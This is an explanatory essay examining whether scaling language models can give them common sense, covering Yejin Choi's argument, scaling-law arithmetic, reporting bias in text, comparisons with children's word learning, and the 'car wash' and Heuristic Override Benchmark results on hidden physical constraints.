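# Can scaling up language models give them the common sense that AI safety needs?

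## The argument that scale will not supply common sense

In artificial intelligence research, common sense means the unstated everyday knowledge of how objects and people behave, and the ability to apply it when it matters. Researchers have wanted machines to have common sense since the 1950s, and for decades they considered this one of the field's hardest problems. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reopened the question of whether machines can have it, because they answer many everyday questions correctly without being programmed with the answers as rules.

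In April 2023 the computer scientist Yejin Choi gave a TED talk, *Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid*, in which she doubted that AI can be safe without robust common sense and that building ever larger models is the right way to teach it. Her case rests on a few claims that researchers can examine separately, but several of its terms need explaining first.

### How developers build a language model

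A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights), which developers train to predict the next piece of text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next at each position in a passage from the internet. The training procedure then shifts each parameter in the direction that raises the probability of the word that did come next. Choi explains this procedure in *Will AI Ever Have Common Sense?*, a 2024 Quanta Magazine interview, and speaks of hundreds of billions of parameters. The next word in the passage always counts as the correct answer, even when the sentence is false.

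Developers then post-train the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material: written examples of good answers, human judgements of its outputs, and tasks in mathematics or programming that software can check automatically. Longer thinking happens when somebody uses the model. The model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, which takes extra computing power for every question. Developers also train models to do this well.

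Brute-force scaling means improving a model mainly by adding parameters, training data and computing power, without changing the method. It accounted for most of the progress up to the time of Choi's talk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when models run, and less from model size alone. Choi tested the early 2023 version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, which belongs to the earlier period. Its failures are evidence about large pretrained models with some post-training, but they do not show how models that reason at length would do.

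### What common sense covers, and what "robust" adds

Choi compares common sense to dark matter. Text is the visible part of language, and unspoken rules about how the world works influence how people use and interpret it. She names two kinds of rules, naive physics and folk psychology. Naive physics is the everyday understanding of objects, such as that unsupported things fall and a full cup spills when it tips. Folk psychology is the everyday understanding of minds, such as that a person running from a stranger is probably afraid. In her talk, Choi also counts norms as part of common sense. *EgoNormia* (2025), a test of how well models understand norms in physical settings, defines them as commonly held expectations about behaviour.

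People agree about common sense less than the name suggests. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used ratings from 2,046 people, each of whom judged 50 statements from a pool of 4,407. Nearly half of those who saw the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up" disagreed with it. A test with a single answer key therefore partly measures agreement with whoever wrote the key. This is a serious problem for proverbs and norms, but it hardly affects simple physical questions such as Choi's examples.

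"Robust" means correct across rewordings, repeated attempts and unusual cases, not only on average. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asks why a system can answer one wording of a question perfectly and struggle with another that any person would take to mean the same. For Choi, robustness is the whole point of common sense. In a podcast interview after the talk, Mindscape's *Yejin Choi on AI and Common Sense*, she describes common sense as the background knowledge that lets people reason about situations they have never faced.

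### An old problem

In December 1958, at a conference in Teddington, England, the computer scientist John McCarthy presented *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). He proposed storing information in a computer's memory as statements in formal logic. The paper may have been the first to propose commonsense reasoning as the key to AI.

Work in this tradition later produced good theories of some parts of the problem, such as reasoning about time, but no general solution. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus (2015) explained why in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers barely understood many of the domains involved, such as plans, goals and dealings between people. Situations that look simple also have a good deal of logical structure. To follow the scene in *The Godfather* with the severed horse's head, for example, a viewer has to work out what the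 sender expected the owner to realise, and what the sender could do next if the owner refused to give in. Finally, everyday conclusions are only plausible, so a method designed for certain conclusions handles them badly.

It is also unclear how general a rule should be. A pin pushed into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot but not in the pin. A rule about sharp objects making holes would have to account for a spade in the ground, a finger through a knitted mitten, and a pin in water, where the hole fills at once.

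The long tail is the obstacle that matters most for language models. A few situations come up very often, and a vast number almost never do. For example, a robot waiter should not pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom. Davis and Marcus doubted that texts often mention this, or that the robot would often need to know it. They observed that research on such problems tends to reach a mediocre level quickly and then advance more and more slowly. They also saw a problem with incentives, because a small amount of commonsense reasoning is not very useful and the benefits might come only when most of the work is done.

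Language models have weakened some of these obstacles. Researchers no longer have to write out everyday knowledge, such as a theory of carrots, by hand. But a model that learns from text sees few examples of rare situations, and it is still unclear how far a learned pattern should generalize. In *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, Choi (2022) rejects hand-built logic as too narrow and brittle, and argues for representing everyday knowledge in natural language. Her disagreement with scaling is therefore one among people who build neural networks, and she expects any solution to use them.

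### Choi's argument and her three examples

The talk is informal. Set out as premises and a conclusion, its argument runs as follows.

1. Language models pass expert examinations and yet fail trivial questions.
2. The failures are a side effect of learning by brute-force scale.
3. Adding similar examples to the training data patches individual cases without teaching the general ability.
4. Safe AI needs the general ability.
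5. Therefore AI needs other methods for learning common sense.

Choi supported the opening premise with three questions she had put to GPT-4. In one, she asked how long 30 pieces of clothing would take to dry in the sun if five pieces took five hours. GPT-4 treated this as a proportion problem and answered 30 hours. It missed that clothes dry at the same time, so 30 pieces would also take five hours if there is room to spread them all out.

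Next she asked how to measure six litres with a 12-litre jug and a six-litre jug. The solution is to fill the six-litre jug. GPT-4 instead gave a four-step procedure: fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, fill the small jug again, and pour again. It concluded that the small jug held six litres, though by then that jug was empty. The first step had already met the goal, and the answer did not account for water leaving a jug when it is poured out. Puzzles with awkward jug sizes are common, and the question's similarity to them may have led GPT-4 to give the same kind of solution.

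The last question was whether cycling over a bridge suspended over nails, screws and broken glass would cause a flat tyre. GPT-4 answered that it was highly likely, but the tyre would touch the surface of the bridge, not the sharp objects underneath. A rider would know this without being told, and the question doesn't state it.

### How well the steps hold

GPT-4 did score above 90% of those who took the Uniform Bar Examination, as Nguyen and colleagues recall, yet it got a trivial question about laundry wrong. Choi's three hand-picked questions prove that such failures existed, but they give no error rate, and she did not report how often she had tried each one. Broader evidence from later models suggests the same contrast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes leading systems as "jagged", excellent on difficult tests and still liable to fail at some basic tasks.

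Choi's claim about what causes the failures is harder to defend. In the talk, she called them "an unavoidable side effect" of brute-force scale because language models are trained to predict words and learn about the world as a by-product. She also pointed out that children pick up basic common sense without reading a trillion words. That comparison makes a good case that there is a more efficient way to learn common sense, but a less efficient way may still work. GPT-4 was also not a product of scale alone. By Choi's own account, the newest systems of 2023 also learned from specially written examples and human ratings, so the mistakes could have come from any stage of training. To isolate the effect of scale, researchers would have to hold the training method fixed and vary the size.

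Choi took a more cautious position under questioning. Chris Anderson, who interviewed her on stage, objected that each new generation of models seemed to bring a large jump, not the inch-by-inch progress her talk had described. Choi agreed that scaling improves performance across the board and called the result real learning. She had already granted in the talk that the largest models acquire more and more commonsense knowledge. But she told him "we don't yet know" whether scale alone would get all the way to common sense. That is hard to reconcile with "unavoidable". The cautious version of her argument is the one that deserves testing, namely that scale adds knowledge and may or may not add the ability to use it reliably.

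Choi's best evidence that patches do not teach the general ability came after the talk. The laundry question became famous, and soon GPT-4 answered it correctly. Choi told Quanta Magazine that when she reordered the clauses, the model failed again for a month or two before it got that version right as well. She then tried a shirt that takes three hours to dry and a pair of trousers that takes five, and the model went back to multiplying. On Mindscape she compared this to whack-a-mole. A person who knows that clothes dry side by side would not need to be taught the trousers version separately.

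The story is suggestive, but it is an anecdote about a product that OpenAI kept changing without disclosing how. It also fits a less discouraging account, in which each update handled a wider range of cases and the remaining failures involved odder ones. Testing successive models on many unseen variants would distinguish the two accounts.

None of the three wrong answers would have hurt anybody, and some commonsense errors are on the side of caution. When Sean Carroll, the host of Mindscape, asked ChatGPT whether he would burn his hands on a skillet that had been in a hot oven the day before, it told him to be very careful. Choi's illustration in the talk was the paperclip thought experiment, in which an AI told to maximise paperclips turns people into raw material, but that case concerns values at least as much as everyday knowledge. Davis and Marcus give an example that connects common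 sense to safety more directly. If a cat runs in front of a house-cleaning robot, the robot should not run it over, sweep it up or put it away on a shelf, and failing to infer this would directly cause an accident. How much common sense a system needs to be safe will depend on what it can do and on whether a person checks its output first.

### Who owns the largest models

Choi also objects to scale because of who would control the models, which is separate from her technical objection. She asked Anderson whether people would like the idea of models that only a few can create and own, even if scaling could fully succeed. In September 2025 she took the point to the United Nations Security Council, arguing in *A Call for Expanding the AI Frontier for All* (Choi, 2025) that the pursuit of scale had left the most advanced models in the hands of a few companies in a few countries, and asking for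 smaller systems that more people could build.

This is a normative claim about power and access, and it falls outside the technical question. Models with excellent common sense could still belong to a handful of firms, and a failure of scaling would not by itself spread ownership more widely. Access does affect the technical question in one practical way, because outside researchers cannot fully inspect the largest models. That is part of the reason nobody outside OpenAI could say what had changed between one laundry answer and the next.

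### What would decide the argument

Choi still thinks that AI systems lack a working model of how the world behaves and that more information will not fix this, according to Morrison's *David, Goliath, and the future of AI*, a Stanford profile from May 2026. She says there that someone who learned to drive in San Francisco can drive in Oklahoma without first collecting millions of examples from Oklahoma. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, who said that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who thinks the age of scaling has ended and another age of research has begun. These are informed opinions about AI in general, so the argument about common sense needs its own evidence. That argument depends on three questions.

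- Does the gap between expert performance and everyday failure close with scale? The test has to be new wordings and unusual cases, since developers can fix any example once it is famous. If the gap closes there, the claim that scale causes the failures falls.
- Does anything else close it better? Choi's conclusion needs a working alternative, whether that is post-training, longer thinking, learning from video and action, or the written collections of everyday knowledge that she favours. Scale could fall short and still be the best method available.
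- How much does safety depend on it? A system may know perfectly well what people expect and act against it, and a system with gaps in its knowledge may do no damage if somebody catches the error in time.

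## What a model learns about everyday life from text, and what text leaves out

During pretraining, a language model learns whatever helps it predict words. How much common sense it can gain from scaling therefore depends on how prediction turns text into stored facts and on which facts people write down.

### From a sentence to a stored regularity

Before a language model processes the sentence "The full plastic cup fell off the table, so she went to get a towel," software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns the tokens into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of weights. After processing everything up to the "a" before "towel," it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. "Broom" might get 20% and "towel" 5% (these figures are invented), with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest.

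The training procedure then looks up the word that came next and computes a penalty called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to that word. The network gave "towel" a probability of 5%, so the loss is 3.0. It would have been 0.7 at 50% and zero at 100%.

For each weight, the training procedure then uses a calculation called backpropagation to work out how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It uses the result, a partial derivative, to shift the weight in the direction that should lower the loss. Afterwards, the model might give "towel" a probability of 5.1%. The same thing happens at every position in the text, over trillions of tokens.

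A second sentence shows how this can store a fact about liquids: "The empty wine glass fell off the table, so she went to get a broom." The floor is wet in the first case and covered in broken glass in the second. A network that has stored only a link between falling objects and brooms will predict the second sentence well and the first one badly. A network whose weights encode that full containers spill and that plastic usually survives a fall will predict both well. Those weights will also lower the loss on sentences about soaked carpets and dripping bags, so training on many different passages adjusts them in the same direction. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) makes the general point that descriptions of events implicitly reflect how the world works, so a network can learn about the world from prediction.

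Training a language model rewards anything that helps predict the next word, whether or not it reflects physics. A model may learn to predict "towel" when "full" appears near "fell" without representing the liquid. Training favours the real regularity over this crude association only where the text contains cases in which the two lead to different predictions, such as when a full cup with a tight lid falls. People write about those cases less often, so the long tail that Davis and Marcus described is also a problem of training data.

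### The scaling law and a worked example

Every prediction has a loss, so researchers can average the loss over a large sample of text and measure how it falls as models grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They summarised the results in a formula:

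L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average loss per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The woman in the example could just as well have gone to get a cloth. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on a limited sample of text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. For example, using ten times as many parameters divides A/N^a by 10^a.

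The constants published in 2022 were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. Rounding had distorted b, and the fitting software had stopped too early, which members of the original team confirmed. The new estimates are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) put both exponents, a and b, at about 0.353, using data from a different collection of web text and assuming that the two were equal.

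Hoffmann's team used their results to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the 2024 constants, N^a is about 5,915, so the size penalty is 0.0815, and D^b is about 27,740, so the text penalty is 0.0752. Adding the floor gives a loss of 1.974. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the penalties fall to 0.0366 and 0.0324, and the loss falls to 1.886.

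| Model | Loss, constants of Hoffmann and colleagues (unrounded) | Loss, constants of Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the parameters, same text | 1.875 | 1.929 |
| Ten times the parameters and ten times the text | 1.806 | 1.886 |

A loss of 1.974 means that the model gives the correct next token a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 13.9%. The larger model reaches 15.2%, and a perfect predictor would reach 16.2%. Computing power for training grows with N times D, so the larger model needs a hundred times as much. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel (2026) writes that "scaling requires exponential investment" and cites an estimate that training costs grow about fivefold a year. He also cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves roughly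 every eight months, so better methods offset part of the cost.

Predictions far beyond the fitted range are unreliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for versions of the formula that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended these versions to 300 times the largest training run, the estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula's predictions got worse the further the predicted runs were from the fitted ones.

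### Why the average hides the rare cases

Even with a perfect forecast of the average loss, a developer would not know which abilities will improve. Suppose that one token in 100,000 depends on knowing that a cup with a lid does not spill, and that a new model raises the probability of the right token in those places from 1% to 90%. The loss there drops from 4.6 to 0.1. The average over all the text drops by only 0.000045, about one two-thousandth of the gain in the worked example, so a developer who watched only the average would not notice whether the model had learned about lids.

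A smooth curve can also be the sum of many separate steps. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, points to a theory in which a model learns independent pieces of knowledge, a few very common and most rare. The average error then falls smoothly, though the model may learn each piece at a different time.

However, something that makes up a tiny share of the text can still appear many times. A case that occurs once in every 100,000 tokens would appear 14 million times in 1.4 trillion tokens. More text should help a good deal with facts of that kind, and the facts at risk are those that appear a handful of times or never. Researchers can also measure abilities separately. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) fitted curves of this type to individual tests, including HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible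 continuation of an everyday scene. A test score is also an average, though, and a later section covers how scores change as models grow.

### What people do not bother to write

The mechanism described so far works only when the text contains the facts. Text often leaves them out because people seldom tell each other what everyone knows. Researchers call the resulting mismatch between the world and descriptions of it "reporting bias".

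The classic evidence comes from *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), in which Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". Writers mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes were about 650 times as likely per mile travelled in the United States. Gordon and Van Durme explained this mismatch between what people write about and what happens with a principle from the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. They also suspected that some basic knowledge is never stated, such as the fact that a person cannot grab something out of reach.

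Early neural language models inherited the problem. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020), one of the first tests, found that models estimated how often common but unmentioned events happen better than their training text did, but overestimated very rare events. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) asked people for the typical colours of 521 objects and compared their answers with books and with models such as GPT-2. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana", because writers seldom mention a banana's colour when it is yellow. The models' answers matched the text more closely than they matched people's judgements.

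People who depend on language for a fact can have the same trouble. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals are consistent with the poor information on colour in what sighted people say. So part of the problem is the text itself, whether a person or a model learns from it. Even a model that reached the floor E in the scaling law would have this problem, because it would be a perfect predictor of human writing and would still expect green bananas wherever people write about them.

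### How unsaid facts show up anyway

Gordon and Van Durme also gave the best reply to their own worry. Speakers reveal what they take for granted in the way they say other things. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that they normally sleep every day. In "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break," the "but" makes sense only if dropped glasses usually break.

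Next-word training is well suited to picking up such traces. To predict "break" after "I dropped the glass, but it didn't", a model needs to have learned that dropped glasses tend to break. A network that takes in the whole sentence can use the connection between dropping and breaking, which simple counts of neighbouring words miss.

Larger models did learn the usual colours of objects, even though text often leaves them unsaid. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the colour test with models of up to 540 billion parameters. For objects with a single typical colour, choosing the colour that books mention most often was right 44% of the time, and GPT-2 was right 40% of the time. Given five examples, the largest version of GPT-3 reached 82% and Google's PaLM 81%. Larger versions of PaLM gave answers closer to human judgements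 and slightly further from the word counts. One possible explanation is that the larger models memorised longer passages that do mention the usual colour. Even so, the results show that a model trained on biased text need not repeat the bias, and that scaling up need not make it worse.

### Does more data remove the bias?

Colour is an easy case because most people agree on it and it takes one word to state. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result about image captions. Someone who posts a photograph rarely says that the cat is to the left of the dog, that there are six cats, or that there are no parrots. The team estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of two billion images with text from the web, express a spatial relation that the picture shows.

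They then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, with different sizes and amounts of training data. One test asked whether a household object was on, under, left of or right of another. Guessing would score 25%, and models of every size scored between 26% and 31%. The models did worse than chance on captions containing "not" because they tended to ignore the word. Captions mention numbers much more often than positions, and counting did improve with scale. But the trend implied that matching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered the scores on three of the four skills tested, which suggests that people everywhere leave out similar things.

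Asking for the missing information worked better. When the researchers had people caption 100 photographs using an older dataset's instructions, 2% of the captions contained a negation and 2% included something about before or after. With instructions to include these things, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. Increasing the share of counting examples in a small round of extra training from 7% to 39% raised another model's counting accuracy from 51% to 54%, a modest gain from about 26,000 examples.

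The title of the paper claims more than these experiments can support. OpenCLIP learns to match captions with images, not to predict the next word. Newer systems did far better on the same tests. Qwen2-VL, with only seven billion parameters, got 98% on spatial relations, and OpenAI's o1, from 2024, got 97% on before and after, though only 65% on negation. Their developers have not published the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether targeted examples made the difference. The results are still evidence against the idea that more of the same web captions will fix the problem.

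The nearest evidence on language models of 2026 concerns abstract words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list whatever comes to mind for words such as "justice", a task psychologists had already given to people. The researchers sorted the answers into categories such as bodily experience, emotion and verbal association. Two groups of people would agree almost perfectly on which kinds of answer each word calls up, with a correlation of about 0.97. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, and larger models were not reliably closer. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. But when the researchers asked the models to rate how strongly a word involves qualities such as colour or emotion, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human level,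 and the ratings improved with model size.

This fits the cautious version of Choi's argument, that scale adds knowledge but does not necessarily make models use it regularly. The support is only indirect, because a model can have unusual associations with "justice" and still have learned that a cup can spill. Physical experience may be harder to learn from text than emotion or colour. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) reports earlier findings that models trained only on text can learn to reason about directions such as left and right, but match human ratings of words least well on sensory and motor features.

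### A child's words and a model's

Choi's best example of a better way to learn is how children do it. Frank estimates that a child takes in 100,000 to a million words a month, with an approximate upper bound of 30 to 40 million by the age of three. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, puts the total at less than 100 million words by the age of 13. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 1.1 trillion words, which is over 10,000 times the total for a 13-year-old. A child would need about 100,000 years to hear that many words at 30,000 a day, the rate that *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes.

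Frank's study suggests one reason for the gap. He analysed parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children aged eight to 36 months could say in English, Norwegian or Japanese. His model of learning has an exponent that equals 1 if every word a child hears counts the same, and exceeds 1 if later experience counts for more. For the children, it was between 10.6 and 13.3. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. When Frank trained GPT-2 networks on up to 24 million words of speech to children, the networks' exponents clustered around 1.

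These were small networks of an old design, and vocabulary is only a small part of common sense. Larger models can also learn a new word from a few examples in a prompt, though Frank notes that this ability typically appears only after training on far more words than any child hears. The comparison also leaves out most of what a child takes in. Choi told Quanta Magazine that babies run little experiments on objects that puzzle them, whereas the text a model trains on, and its order, are chosen for it. *Baby Scale* (2026), which examined models trained on the language that individual children heard, concludes that the composition and coverage of the input matter as well as its quantity, and that future work should include what children see. A later section covers learning from video.

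Even so, an inefficient learner may still end up learning the same things. Frank found that multiplying his models' training text by a given factor always removed the same share of the remaining reducible loss. In the 2024 version of the scaling law, each tenfold increase in text removes about 57% of the loss due to limited text. Such a learner keeps getting closer to the minimum loss, though each step takes more text than the last. Inefficiency becomes a barrier only if the text runs out first, or if the missing knowledge leaves too little trace in text for any amount of text to help.

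### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the supply of text in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and later revised their figures. They estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of this is good enough to train on, but developers can reuse that part several times before repetition stops helping. Counting repeats, the usable supply is roughly 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets of 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would exhaust the supply between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

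Developers may reach that point sooner if they train small models on unusually large amounts of text. About 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers deliberately use far more, because a small model is cheaper to run once trained.

The shortage hardly affects average loss. At 400 trillion tokens, the 2024 formula gives a text penalty of about 0.01, though that amount of text is far outside the range of the data behind the formula. A large enough model trained on the whole web would predict typical human writing almost as well as anything could. It would still lack the knowledge that the web hardly contains, and training on the same pages again would add no new examples of it.

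Developers can use synthetic data, which is text that models write for other models to learn from, to supply what people would never bother to write, such as thousands of scenes in which someone explains why a cup with a lid stayed dry. This counters reporting bias directly, as the caption instructions did. But models that write without such instructions tend to leave out what people leave out, because they learned from human writing. Even with instructions, models make mistakes. Kamath's team examined training captions that GPT-4 had written when asked for counts and positions, and many of the counts and spatial descriptions were wrong, with "left of" where the object was on the right. Software can check a synthetic proof or program before a model trains on it, but it can't do the same for a made-up story about a spilled drink, so the story's value depends on how much the model that wrote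 it had already learned about spills.

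## How a visible detail outweighs an unstated physical requirement

A model can learn a fact from text and still fail to use it when a question depends on it. A Mastodon user made this failure famous in February 2026 when he told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, which would have left the car at home.

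The short distance is a salient cue, a visible detail that suggests an answer. The need to have the car at the car wash is a hidden constraint, an unstated requirement that determines the right answer. Most people find the explanation obvious once they hear it, and it requires no specialist knowledge.

### 53 models and 10,000 people

Four days after the post, Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one interface, published a larger test. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Felix Wunderlich asked 53 models the question with no other instructions. Each had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. On a single try, 11 chose driving. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five chose driving every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 15 chose it at least once, and 33 never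 did, including GPT-5.2 and every Claude model except Opus 4.6.

The usual reasons for the wrong answers were that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. One reply in Opper's *10x run results* was that the owner would want to leave the car at the car wash anyway, so should walk there and drive the clean car home. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer was to walk, even though its output mentioned that the car might have to go through an automatic wash.

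Some right answers were no better reasoned than the wrong ones. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on the first try because producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking would pollute more than a 50-metre drive. In the next ten runs it gave the same argument but answered "walk" every time.

Many people objected that humans would fail the question too, so Wunderlich turned to Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements for AI developers. Rapidata showed 10,000 people the same question and two choices, with no further context. 71.5% chose driving, about the same rate as GPT-5, which chose it in seven out of ten runs.

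The human figure should be treated with some caution. The vendor that ran the model test also arranged the human control and published it in an article that recommends one of the vendor's own products. Wunderlich says people had two buttons and no time to think, so the control measures quick answers. He does not describe who took part or how Rapidata dealt with careless replies. Such gaps are common. *Position*, a paper on human baselines in AI testing, reviewed 115 baselines and found that current methods lack rigour and documentation.

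The question is also odd, because someone who asks whether to walk to a car wash seems to believe that walking could work. A listener might therefore assume that the car is already there, which may explain why some of the 28.5% of people who chose walking did so. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the research scientist Marina Danilevsky says that such challenges test whether a model can work out what the user intends. But the assumption that the car is already there explains the models' errors less well, because their stated reasons were mostly about distance and fuel and did not mention a car already at the car wash.

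### What happens as the distance grows

One question with two possible answers cannot show how much weight a model gives to the distance and how much to the constraint. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured both. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because these allow researchers to read the exact probability of each possible next word. After each question they added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

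s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

This log-odds score is positive when the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive" and negative when it gives "walk" a lower one. Each additional point multiplies the odds of "walk" by about 2.7. With the car wash 100 metres away, Qwen3-32B averaged 5.9, which makes "walk" about 365 times as probable as "drive". GPT-OSS-120B averaged −2.4, which makes "drive" about 11 times as probable as "walk".

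Li's team tried six wordings each of three errands: washing the car, filling its tank and replacing a flat tyre. Six of the seven models together favoured driving in only 9 of 108 cases, while the seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured it in 16 of 18. Model size made no consistent difference on the car wash question, where Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters had average scores of 13.8, 4.7, 12.0 and 5.9. None of the models could write out reasoning first, so these results describe only immediate answers.

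The team then varied the distance in 14 steps, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for both the car wash and a trip to a coffee shop, where the car is optional. The car wash score fell as the distance grew, and in every model its curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. If the hidden constraint governed the decision, the distance to the car wash would not matter, and the score would stay below zero at every distance. Instead, the constraint shifted the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 points depending on the model.

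At a distance of 10 metres, Qwen3-32B's score in favour of walking was 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash. Needing the car at the car wash lowered the score, but the model still strongly favoured walking. It first favoured driving at five kilometres for the coffee shop and at two kilometres for the car wash, and it still favoured walking when the car wash was one kilometre away.

GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, but its score changed with distance too. It had only a weak preference for walking to begin with, scoring 0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, so an average shift of 2.5 points was enough to change its answer to driving. Qwen3-4B's score shifted four times as far, but the model still got the question wrong because it started with a much stronger preference for walking, at 26.7. The shifts are only roughly comparable because raw scores have different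 ranges in different models, but a model can evidently pass the test without giving the constraint much weight.

GPT-OSS-120B's results also depend heavily on the format. In Wunderlich's test, which required the model to write out its reasoning and placed the car wash 50 metres away, it chose driving in one of ten runs.

As a further check, Li's team replaced either the goal or the distance in the question with something vaguer or contradictory. Changing the distance moved every model towards driving. Changing the goal, which implies the constraint, had smaller and less consistent effects. The size of the difference varied widely with the replacement text, and the team bases its conclusions on the distance curves.

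A constraint can also outweigh the salient cue. When that cue was the low price of a shop that could not do the job, five of six models rejected the shop at every price from zero to $500. Price still affected their scores, but the constraint had a larger effect. These results show how the answer depends on the question, but not what the network computes to produce it.

### Which constraints models miss

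To find out how common the failure is, Li's team wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts, and ran 14 models on each prompt ten times. In 142 of the prompts, a hidden constraint from one of five families rules out the action that the salient cue suggests.

| Family | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Capability | A person cannot carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
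| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is not fit to drive | 93.3% |
| Scope | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed at that hour | 81.7% |

Presence was the hardest family for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 got 60.6% of these prompts right and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%, though Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 91.1%. Presence prompts may be harder because the model has to account for an object's location, which the question doesn't mention. In the other families, the obstacle is often a property of something in the question, such as a sofa's weight.

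Accuracy also fell as the cue got stronger. For 19 scenarios, Li's team wrote strong, medium and weak versions of the same cue. In one scenario, the car wash was "literally 50 meters" from the front door, a ten-minute walk away, or two miles away. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one. This result agrees with the distance curves, and the test covered more situations and included closed commercial models.

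A language model graded the answers, and two people who checked 300 of them agreed with it 89.7% of the time. Grading errors at that rate could not explain the gap between presence and the other families.

### Why a right answer can mislead

A model that always answered "drive" when asked whether to walk or drive would get every version of the car wash question right without taking the car into account. BrainBench (a set of 100 brainteasers) and most similar tests score each question in isolation, so they would give these answers full marks.

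To test whether a model notices an unstated physical requirement, a researcher can write two nearly identical questions, one where the requirement applies and one where it does not. For example, a person who goes to the car wash to wash their car has to bring it, but a person who goes there to buy a gift card can leave the car at home. A model that has understood the situation should switch its answer from "drive" to "walk" when the errand changes to buying a gift card.

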